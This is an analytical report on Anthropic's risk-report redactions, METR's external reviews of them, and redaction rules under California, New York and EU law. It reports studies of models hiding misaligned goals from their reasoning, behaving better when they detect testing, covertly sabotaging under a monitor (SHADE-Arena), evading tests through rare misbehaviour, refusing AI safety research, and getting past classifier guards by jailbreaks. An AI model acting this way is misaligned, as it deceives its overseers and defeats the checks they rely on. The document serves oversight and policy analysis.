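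METR raised a related objection, which it classed as significant. It argued that a model might naturally leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, or learn to do so in training, particularly under the kind of pressure Anthropic had now acknowledged. Anthropic's argument that it would have noticed other signs of deception was therefore weaker than it appeared, in METR's view. METR still thought significant hidden misalignment was unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

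Anthropic's own staff had the facts wrong, and METR found out because it asked a specific question and did not accept the first answer. A reviewer who only compared the redacted and unredacted versions would have had no reason to suspect this problem, because it did not come from a redaction. In this review, the questioning probably improved the accuracy of the public report more than the check on redactions did.

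Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* also disclosed the matter, though in milder terms. It said that some aspects of training for earlier models "could in principle" have directly penalised unwanted content in their reasoning, and that this was not the case for Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. Someone who had read only the card might think the problem was only theoretical. The card also says that the newer models learned partly from reasoning text produced by older ones, so the earlier training may have affected them indirectly.

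Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company accidentally trained against the written reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in around 8% of training episodes. Redwood, an AI safety research group, counts this as at least the second independent incident in which Anthropic accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to the training signal. A developer can evidently be mistaken about its own training more than once, so even a sincere answer to a checklist needs some follow-up.

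METR followed up on four subjects besides training pressure, including the effective-compute estimate and the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic supplied evidence on the monitors' accuracy. METR considered testing them with its own collection of recorded model misbehaviour, but decided the behaviours were too different from those Anthropic was looking for. METR also asked about early versions of Opus 4 that had sometimes taken on the persona of a deceptive AI, likely because they had trained on published transcripts from Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared evidence on this too, but in the public report it says only that it added "additional mitigations" which largely stopped the behaviour.

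The last question was whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on. According to METR, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. This answer is slightly narrower than the question, since it might not cover an employee who complained that a system card was inaccurate without alleging a breach of the policy.

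### How far the review could go

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier version of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The public can read the remaining issues but has no list of those resolved privately, so it cannot tell how much weaker the first draft of the report was. The internal Stress-Testing team also endorsed the risk rating, though Bowman and colleagues noted that both reviews raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

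Only one of the three remaining significant issues was about missing information. METR complained that Anthropic had not explained how it decided how complex an act of sabotage would have to be, mainly for tampering with safety research and for poisoning the training data of future models. METR thought such sabotage might conceivably be within reach of current systems if Anthropic took no precautions. It could not find the explanation even in the unredacted report. This was the most serious information gap METR identified, and because the explanation was omitted rather than redacted, no mark in the text would have alerted readers to it.

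METR had limited means of checking Anthropic's statements. It had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to look for misrepresentations. Anthropic openly called for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one employee of a large company is unlikely to know about all ten assumptions, and the mistake about training pressure shows how easily one team can be unaware of what another knows.

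There were some reasons to trust the review. In a talk a month later, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic and could request information directly from many parts of the company. Anthropic had the right to read METR's text before publication and made no changes to it. Bowman also admitted that external review had been "tricky to set up", and that it took a few attempts to work out what METR should ask for and in what form.

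The exercise also took about six months, and Bowman wanted future ones to go much faster. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the report could not have informed anyone's decision to start using it. By the end of October, Anthropic had also released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it said the report's reasoning did not straightforwardly cover either.

METR acknowledged the review's largest weakness when announcing it. For many claims, METR said, it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and its current practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. Such a developer could word each answer carefully, or keep a damaging result out of any document a reviewer was likely to request. METR had also reviewed a case Anthropic built around risks Anthropic selected, rather than investigating the model independently and deciding what the risks were. With Opus 4, METR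 could rely on the model's limited abilities when it was unsure of the other evidence. It expected verification to matter more as models became capable of subverting tests and safeguards.

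## Laws and company policies that say what may be withheld

Anthropic chose to mark the redactions in its October 2025 report. A month earlier, California had passed a law requiring developers to describe their redactions, but it had not yet taken effect. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice published in summer 2025 promise to give regulators the full text of their safety documents, while the public gets a summary at most. In March 2026, New York changed its own law to be close to California's, and Anthropic added commitments on redaction to its policy that year. All of these rules let developers withhold sensitive material, but they differ most in whether anyone outside the company gets to see it.

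### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of that size, and a system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators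 took part.

In these documents, a developer may make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Unlike Anthropic's own list of reasons, this list is closed, so a developer cannot lawfully redact a result just because it is embarrassing. The redaction must also be necessary for one of the listed purposes, so it is not enough that the information is sensitive. But the developer does not have to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in knowing it, which the Seoul commitments would require, so it can redact a genuine trade secret even if readers need it to judge a risk.

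The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to describe applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", which is a potentially large exception. A developer could argue that even naming the subject of a redacted passage would help an attacker. The clause also does not explicitly require the developer to mark where text was removed. On a plain reading, one general statement at the front of a document might be enough, leaving readers unable to match reasons to passages, as with the GPT-4 report.

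Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The redaction clause covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to the large ones. The law sets no separate penalty for an unjustified redaction, so the Attorney General would presumably have to argue that a badly redacted document fails to comply with the law. A million dollars is little to a company with billions in revenue, though the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit over a safety document might hurt it more.

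The Attorney General would also need a reason to suspect the redaction. Developers must keep the unredacted text, which preserves the evidence in case of a dispute, but they do not have to file it with any official. Large developers do send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. But the developers write them, so the summaries give the state no independent check on what they have removed from other documents.

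### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley writes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended act closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

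New York's redaction rules are nearly identical to California's. Davis Polk, in *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, lists the same grounds: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with federal or state law. As in California, developers must describe the character and justification of any redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause applies to transparency reports, and a system card can serve as one if it includes the required items, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must send their summaries on internal use to New York's Department of Financial Services.

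The RAISE Act originally let officials check redactions without suing first. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, developers had to show the unredacted safety protocol to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division on request. They also had to keep the unredacted version for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with them. Its safety and security chapter concerns only "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies.

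The code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, separates the regulator's version of a document from the public's. Companies that sign it give the European AI Office, part of the Commission, unredacted access to their safety frameworks within five business days of approving them. They also give the office a Model Report for each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim report and the office thinks they are acting in good faith. They may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it, not because the information is commercially sensitive or might leak. The AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what the office can pass on.

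A Model Report contains far more than California requires a developer to publish. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a detailed argument that those risks are acceptable, the limitations of the safety measures, and a description of every security measure. For each relevant evaluation, the company also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick only flattering ones.

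The public has a much weaker claim to see these documents. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies may remove material to avoid undermining their safety and security measures and to protect sensitive commercial information. They don't have to show that a removal is necessary, weigh it against the public interest, mark it or explain it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of this kind.

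The EU has the strongest rule on who sees the full text but the weakest on telling readers about removals. This arrangement depends on the AI Office having enough qualified people to read what it receives. The drafting chairs doubted that it did. They praised the staff but wrote that the office needed many more, and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100. Following the code is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the AI Act by other means. The Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026.

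### Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and introduced regular risk reports. In that version, Anthropic said it would aim to minimise redactions and gave the same four reasons for making them as it does now. It promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but did not commit to telling readers where or why it had redacted anything.

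Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Changes affecting redaction or its review |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Sets the four reasons for redaction and the conditions for compulsory external review |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Rewords the capability threshold that helps trigger the review |
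| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | None |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Requires disclosure of redactions; narrows staff access to the full text; lets reviewers divide a report between them; revises the threshold again |

In the July revision of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report. It only "aims" to give a brief justification, and warns that this will often be very high-level. Anthropic noted that its previous risk report already met the new standard, so the revision turned an existing practice into a commitment.

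The same revision gave fewer employees a right to the full text. Anthropic now promises to share it with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a "minimally redacted" version. The company explained that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as its workforce grows. This is a reasonable security precaution, but Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and there may now be fewer of them. The policy doesn't state how the company chooses the 200. A group that included engineers from many teams would be a better check than one made up mostly of managers and people who wrote the report.

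Anthropic must commission an external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" under the policy's materiality test. It can therefore redact a report on less capable models to any extent without an external review. Anthropic judges both conditions itself, although any one of four parties can declare a report significantly redacted: the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

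The first condition depends on how Anthropic defines automated AI research, and the company has changed this definition twice. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, either the model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there had to be a "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. The company had technical reasons for these changes, but each one also altered when an outsider must check its redactions.

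The Trust's power to request a review, added in April, partly makes up for this because it doesn't depend on either condition. The Trust can request a public or private review of a whole report or only some sections.

In a full external review, Anthropic may withhold from reviewers only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It says it would not redact material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. It sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Since July, Anthropic has been allowed to give different sections to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This lets security specialists review the security sections, but it makes materiality harder to judge, because a redacted weakness in the security section might undermine an argument in another section that the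 same reviewer never sees in full.

GovAI, an organisation that researches AI governance, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the risk reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. It hoped other companies would adopt such reports.

### Other companies' policies

The other leading American developers had all written their frameworks before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the versions current that November to April (OpenAI), July (Meta), August (xAI) and 22 September (Google DeepMind), a week before the signing.

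The closest equivalent to Anthropic's clause is in OpenAI's framework, which lets the company publish results and safeguards in redacted or summarised form. Google's reservation about proprietary and sensitive information applies to what it tells governments. In the EU, a company that has signed the code cannot withhold a Model Report from the AI Office on commercial grounds.

Regardless of these frameworks, a company that meets California's definitions must follow the state's redaction clause in any document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic could argue that its risk reports are voluntary and that the clause therefore does not cover them, because it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53 through a separate compliance framework. If that is right, only Anthropic's own policy requires it to disclose the redactions in those reports.

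### The rules side by side

| Rule | Grounds for redaction | Duty to mark | Duty to explain | Who sees the full text | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, federal or state law | Only through the required description | Yes, as far as the underlying concern permits | No outsider automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
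| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Nearly identical to California's | Only through the required description | Yes | The developer keeps it for five years | None before the law takes effect in 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | For the public summary: protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | No | No | The AI Office, unless national security law forbids it | None in the code; the Commission enforces the AI Act itself |
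| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and possibly others | Yes | An aim, often at a very high level | At least 200 employees, and external reviewers in some cases | None in the policy |
| OpenAI, publication clause | "Where necessary", for example for intellectual property or safety | No | No | An internal group of company leaders | None in the clause |

Suppose a developer's full report contains this passage: "Two employees must approve the copying of model weights. The check does not yet run on one research cluster, which 40 engineers can use." The developer wants to publish the first sentence and withhold the second. Whether it may do so depends heavily on which law or company policy applies.

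In California, the developer would have a good case for the redaction. Knowing about the unprotected cluster would help a thief, so withholding it is probably necessary for cybersecurity. The developer would have to describe what it removed, but "details of access controls, withheld for cybersecurity" would probably be enough. Readers would then know that something about the approval rule was missing, but not that the missing sentence describes a gap in the rule. From 2027, the result in New York should be much the same.

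Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive both sentences. The developer must describe all its security measures and explain how they meet its security goal, which has to cover insider threats. The developer would struggle to do this honestly without mentioning a cluster where 40 people can bypass the main control. But in the public summary, it could print the first sentence and drop the second without marking the omission. Readers would believe that the check applied everywhere.

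Anthropic's policy would require a mark where the sentence was removed, and probably a short reference to public safety. At least 200 employees would see the missing sentence, and some of them might know whether the report understated the gap. An external reviewer would see it only if the conditions for a review were met or the Trust asked for one. Under OpenAI's clause, a developer could replace the whole passage with a true summary that hides the gap, such as "We use multi-party approval to protect model weights".

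### Material that was never in the document

Redaction rules apply to text that a developer has written and then removed. A developer can avoid every duty in the redaction clause by leaving a detail out of its first draft, because there is then nothing to mark, describe or keep for five years.

This is a serious problem in California because the law requires summaries, which leave out detail. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer that wrote only that its monitor "caught most staged attacks" would still have summarised the result. Companies have little reason to write more than they must. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on both the EU code and SB 53, likewise provides for detailed records inside the company and summaries for the public.

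Unmarked omissions most clearly break the law when they leave out content it specifically requires. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A framework that omitted weight security would violate this requirement, but one that described the two-person rule in general terms would probably comply, even if it didn't mention the cluster. The law requires transparency reports only for models above the computing threshold, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computation would not have to publish one.

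Safety incidents can also go unmentioned. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The definition is also narrow, since the theft of a model's weights counts under the category for unauthorised access only if it results in death or injury.

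The EU code handles this problem better than the American laws because a company must give the AI Office all relevant results, even those it would not have chosen to write up. The office can also request detailed descriptions of tests and safeguards, which companies must keep for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Anthropic's policy is also broader than California's law. It requires the company's risk reports to cover any other considerations "material to our risk analysis" and noteworthy departures from the safeguards it last described. Under both the code and the policy, the company initially decides what is relevant.

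California also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This rule covers voluntary publications, so it could apply to an omission in a risk report that the redaction clause doesn't cover. In the invented case, a statement that two employees must approve the copying of weights is arguably misleading if 40 engineers can copy them alone. If the developer said nothing about weight security, the omission would be much harder to challenge, since there would be no statement to call misleading. The developer also has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's mistaken answer to METR about training pressure shows how a company can publish something wrong without intending to deceive.

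The Attorney General would most likely need a tip from an employee to bring such a case. SB 53's new protections for staff who report violations to the state cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only used the unprotected cluster might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

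## February to May 2026: labelled redactions, and evidence left out without a label

In February 2026, Anthropic published two risk reports, one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and one on catastrophic risks from all of the company's models. It gave a reason for nearly every redaction in them. METR reviewed the whole sabotage report and one section of the company-wide report, and had few objections to the redactions it checked. It found a more serious problem in a section with no redactions, where Anthropic had misstated the result of a staff survey that its argument relied on heavily.

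### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, the same rating it gave Opus 4 in October 2025. It sent METR a draft of the report with proposed redactions on 11 February and a revised draft on 3 March, and METR reviewed both. In a post on 12 March, METR (2026) recommended reading its review of the February draft, because that review covers the report as METR originally received it.

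Anthropic made five redactions and gave its reasons in footnotes, citing "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one. In October it had given no reasons for individual redactions, so METR could say only that everything removed fell under one of the company's two general grounds. This time METR could compare each stated reason with the redacted text. It used the same four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) as it had in October.

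METR considered the four intellectual-property labels appropriate overall, but noted that one of the passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Intellectual property suggests a method or design that a rival could copy, while commercially sensitive information can be anything a company would rather its competitors or customers did not know, such as the terms of a large contract. If a company labels both as intellectual property, readers will think it is protecting an invention when it may be protecting a business relationship.

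METR would have widened the remaining label to "public safety and operational security reasons". Operational security means keeping adversaries from learning about one's defences and procedures. The public also has an interest in a developer's defences, but from the added words readers would have known that the passage at least partly concerned Anthropic's own protection.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself, so that redaction, even if justified, may have been longer than necessary. METR did not identify the passage, so readers cannot press Anthropic to release it. Anthropic revised the report enough for METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. But METR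 repeated its remark about the passage in its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March draft, so Anthropic had apparently not changed that redaction by then.

The redactions did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. In March, METR named no redactions that were material to its overall assessment, whereas it had named two in October. It agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but had two main objections to Anthropic's argument. One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model has no dangerous goals. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. METR did not tie either objection to a redacted passage.

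### Eighteen redactions in the company-wide report

Later in February, Anthropic published the company-wide report with 18 redaction marks. Anthropic labelled six as intellectual property and ten as public safety, and gave no reason for the other two.

Many of the redactions concern safeguards against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifier guards, which are separate AI filters that block dangerous questions and answers in real time. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such protections, and a universal jailbreak works on many questions without being redesigned for each.

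| Place in the report | What the surrounding text says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3.1, reliability on complex tasks | Opus 4.6 makes errors that would probably prevent it from hiding secret goals across many tests | Intellectual property |
| 2.6.4, poisoning of training data | Automatic filters cover much, but not all, of the training data | Intellectual property |
| 2.6.7, sabotage at other AI developers | Similar risks apply where other developers use Claude for important research | Intellectual property |
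| 2.8.1.2, Claude Gov | The version for government cooperates more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse | Intellectual property |
| 2.8.1.2, Claude Gov, conclusion | Anthropic sees no reason for specific concern about sabotage | Intellectual property |
| 4.5.2.3, access controls | Anthropic manually vets customers who need access without the classifier guards | Public safety |
| 4.5.2.3, access controls, end | Apart from two notable cases, a few hundred users have such access | Public safety |
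| 4.5.2.4, bug bounty | More than 100 outside hackers a month, on average, look for jailbreaks | Public safety |
| 4.5.2.5, threat intelligence | Contractors search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys | Public safety |
| 4.5.2.8 | None: Anthropic removed the whole section and its title | Public safety |
| 4.5.2.9, recent changes, item 2 | New criteria help judge whether a customer's exemption could raise the risk of harm | Public safety |
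| 4.5.2.9, recent changes, item 3 | None: Anthropic removed the whole item | None |
| 4.6.2.2.1, evidence on jailbreaks | In most cases, jailbreaks appear to make the model less capable | Public safety |
| 4.6.2.3, threat variant 6 | A thief who shared a stolen model widely would have to escape Anthropic's notice | Public safety |
| 4.6.2.3, threat variant 7 | None: Anthropic removed the whole item | None |
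| Appendix 7.2, continuity with past models | Opus 4.6 differs too little from Opus 4.5 for dramatic changes in capabilities | Intellectual property |
| Appendix 7.7 | None: Anthropic removed the whole appendix and its title | Public safety |
| Appendix 7.8.2, weight-security controls | A second employee must approve access to model weights | Public safety |

Anthropic had also redacted two of these subjects, the filters on training data and the comparison between successive models, in October 2025. It told readers then that the private version of the comparison included an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but it gave no reason for the redaction. The February footnote reads only "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection", which gives a reason but doesn't describe what was removed. California's SB 53, where it applies, requires both.

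Readers can reasonably guess which redactions METR had checked. Anthropic says the sabotage section of this report is nearly identical to the standalone sabotage report. Apart from the passage on Claude Gov, that section and its supporting appendices contain four redactions for intellectual property and the public-safety redaction on access to model weights. The total matches the five that METR counted, although this could be a coincidence. If they are the same five, the passage without intellectual property may be the one about other AI developers, because details of who uses Claude and how would be sensitive without being an invention. METR's suggestion about operational security would also fit the redaction on access to weights.

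The intellectual-property label on the first Claude Gov redaction is harder to assess. Anthropic built this version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work and trained it to refuse less often. In tests it sometimes cooperated with apparent misuse beyond what Anthropic had meant to allow. The label would fit a description of the training method, but not a list of the tasks that government customers wanted, for which a reader would expect the stated reason to be national security or a contract.

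### Whole items removed

In four places, Anthropic removed a complete item and left no surrounding text to suggest what it had been about. The list of contents shows Appendix 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", but it omits Section 4.5.2.8, skipping from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. A reader would learn of that removal only by noticing the gap or reaching page 71.

The removal of threat variant 7 probably most limits a reader's ability to judge the conclusion. Anthropic's argument about known chemical and biological weapons starts with the danger it considers most likely, an attacker who uses a publicly known jailbreak. Anthropic then lists seven other ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, such as buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's access or stealing the weights. For each of the six that readers can see, it explains why it thinks the danger is limited. For variant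 7, it removed both the threat and the explanation, leaving only its general remark that these routes are less likely than a publicly known jailbreak. Anthropic may have had a very good reason, since describing an unfamiliar way around the safeguards could help someone use it, but it gave no reason where it made the removal.

A reader cannot tell whether the redacted item in the list of recent changes made the system safer, because some of the other changes tightened safeguards and another weakened one. Since November 2025, for example, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees rather than to everyone. But it also gave less priority to offline monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks after the fact, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

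The number of marks is also a poor guide to the number of secrets. Section 4.5.2.8 is in a list of safeguards, item 3 is in a list of changes to safeguards, and variant 7 is in a list of threats. All three, and Appendix 7.7, could concern a single safeguard and the attack it is meant to stop, but they could just as well concern four separate matters.

Anthropic disclosed much in this part of the report that it could have withheld, including that one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifier guards. It also admitted that fixing the jailbreaks found by hired testers and bounty hunters had taken longer than it had hoped. It did not say how long the fixes took or how many jailbreaks there were, and it did not label either omission. In May 2025 the company had predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five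 to ten. It now reported that it knew of none in at least the previous six months. The time taken to fix a jailbreak matters for that prediction because attackers can use the jailbreak until Anthropic fixes it.

METR approved five redactions in its March review, but at least 13 of the report's 18 fall outside that review, including all ten in the section on known chemical and biological weapons. METR noted in May that it had not reviewed either of the report's two sections on such weapons. Misuse is a more plausible concern for these redactions than for the others, and they also hide the most of Anthropic's argument.

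### The appendix that may not exist

Anthropic twice refers readers to Appendix 7.12 for details of model weight security, but the appendices in the public version end at 7.9. Appendix 7.8 covers weight security.

A numbering error is the most likely explanation. Anthropic probably moved or merged some appendices while drafting and forgot to update the references. As some evidence of this, Anthropic elsewhere calls a section of the report's main text, on the benefits of its work, "this appendix". That section was presumably an appendix in an earlier draft. But if weight security moved from 7.12 to 7.8, Anthropic must have moved, merged or cut four appendices that came before it, and the section on benefits accounts for only one.

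A reader would see the same thing if Anthropic had removed appendices without marking them. In February, its policy did not yet commit it to disclosing every redaction. METR had confirmed that Anthropic marked every removal in the October report, but METR reviewed only one section of the company-wide report and gave no such assurance about the rest. Anthropic could clarify whether it removed any appendices with a one-line correction.

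### Issues resolved by private correspondence

While reviewing the sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. Some answers satisfied METR but did not appear in the report. METR recorded these objections in its public review with the label "issue resolved by private correspondence", which means that its agreement depends on nonpublic evidence. METR applied the label to three issues in the February draft, and two of them show how much readers can learn from such a record.

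One issue concerned Subversion Strategy, a test Anthropic used to study whether a model could misbehave rarely enough to go unnoticed in testing but often enough to do so at least once in wide use. Anthropic left out the score, writing that it had not managed to get the model's best performance and did not trust the results. METR still wanted to know the score, because a high one would have been worrying even in a flawed test. A model that had not reached its best performance could presumably do better still. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low. METR withdrew its objection, reported the answer in its review, and noted that Anthropic had added information on the point to the March draft.

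The other issue concerned earlier Claude models' occasional refusals to help with AI safety research, which the UK AI Security Institute had noticed in its own testing. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had improved significantly. METR first objected that the improvement was not much evidence of anything without an analysis of its cause. For instance, if Anthropic had trained the model specifically to stop these refusals, the change might reveal little about the model's general attitude to safety work. Anthropic then gave METR some information about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without publishing what it had learned, so readers cannot judge the explanation for themselves.

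Other private answers changed how METR weighed the evidence but did not fully resolve its concerns. Anthropic had used an older Claude model to scan its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. It reported that no environment had scored above 18 out of 100, apart from "a small minority" where the scan failed. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of environments, and that Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor and published the 4% figure.

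Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, the covert-task test it had also used on Opus 4, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. The company-wide report gives the model's success rate as 18% when the monitor could read its reasoning, without warning that the figure may be too high. The error made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed mistakes. The public could not take the problems into account until METR published its review.

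The marked redactions had little influence, but some information that Anthropic kept private did make METR less confident in one of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good record was reassuring. It gave METR private details of how scale and training had changed between the two. METR considered these alongside its own measurements and concluded that the changes were too significant for it to draw strong reassurance from Opus 4.5. METR classed this as a minor issue and, during Anthropic's publication review, reworded its description of the issue to reveal less about the changes.

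### The survey of 16 employees

METR's second review covered the company-wide report's section on automated research, the possibility that AI could take over or greatly speed up scientific work, including work on AI itself. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low. The five-page section has no marked redactions, but METR noted in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. Readers had only summaries of this evidence, which came from internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs that progress was accelerating, and a staff survey.

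Anthropic wrote that its judgement rested "primarily" on the survey. This was because the tests had stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The table shows their answers and how the published reports presented them.

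| Stage | Result | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 said it was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said it was already possible | The Opus 4.6 system card |
| After Anthropic questioned the five who had not answered "unlikely" | 15 said it was unlikely; 1 never answered the question directly | METR's May review |
| Published summary | None of the 16 believed the model met the threshold | The system card and both risk reports |

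The published summary was inaccurate because Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic told METR that the employee "was clearly answering something different" in the original survey. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to discard the original answer, but it does not show what the employee thought about the intended question. METR proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50%.

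Nobody could have found this mistake by comparing Anthropic's public documents. The system card, unlike the company-wide report, says that five employees first gave other answers. But it also says that Anthropic followed up with the five, and that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anyone reading that would assume that all five had changed their answers.

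METR also assumed this. In its March review of the sabotage report, which cites the same survey, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. By then its staff had read the unredacted report and exchanged many messages with Anthropic about it. They learned about the missing answer only during the second review, which began on 6 March, when Anthropic sent METR a supplementary document that included the survey questions and details of the follow-up. Anthropic explained in correspondence what had happened with the fifth employee. Anthropic therefore disclosed the problem itself, which suggests carelessness more than an attempt to mislead. It also means that METR depended on the company's candour to find the problem.

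When METR (2026) announced the review on 8 May, it classed the one missing answer out of 16 as a significant issue. That category covers problems that create meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. The error was small, and METR had larger doubts about whether the survey could support the conclusion even with an accurate count.

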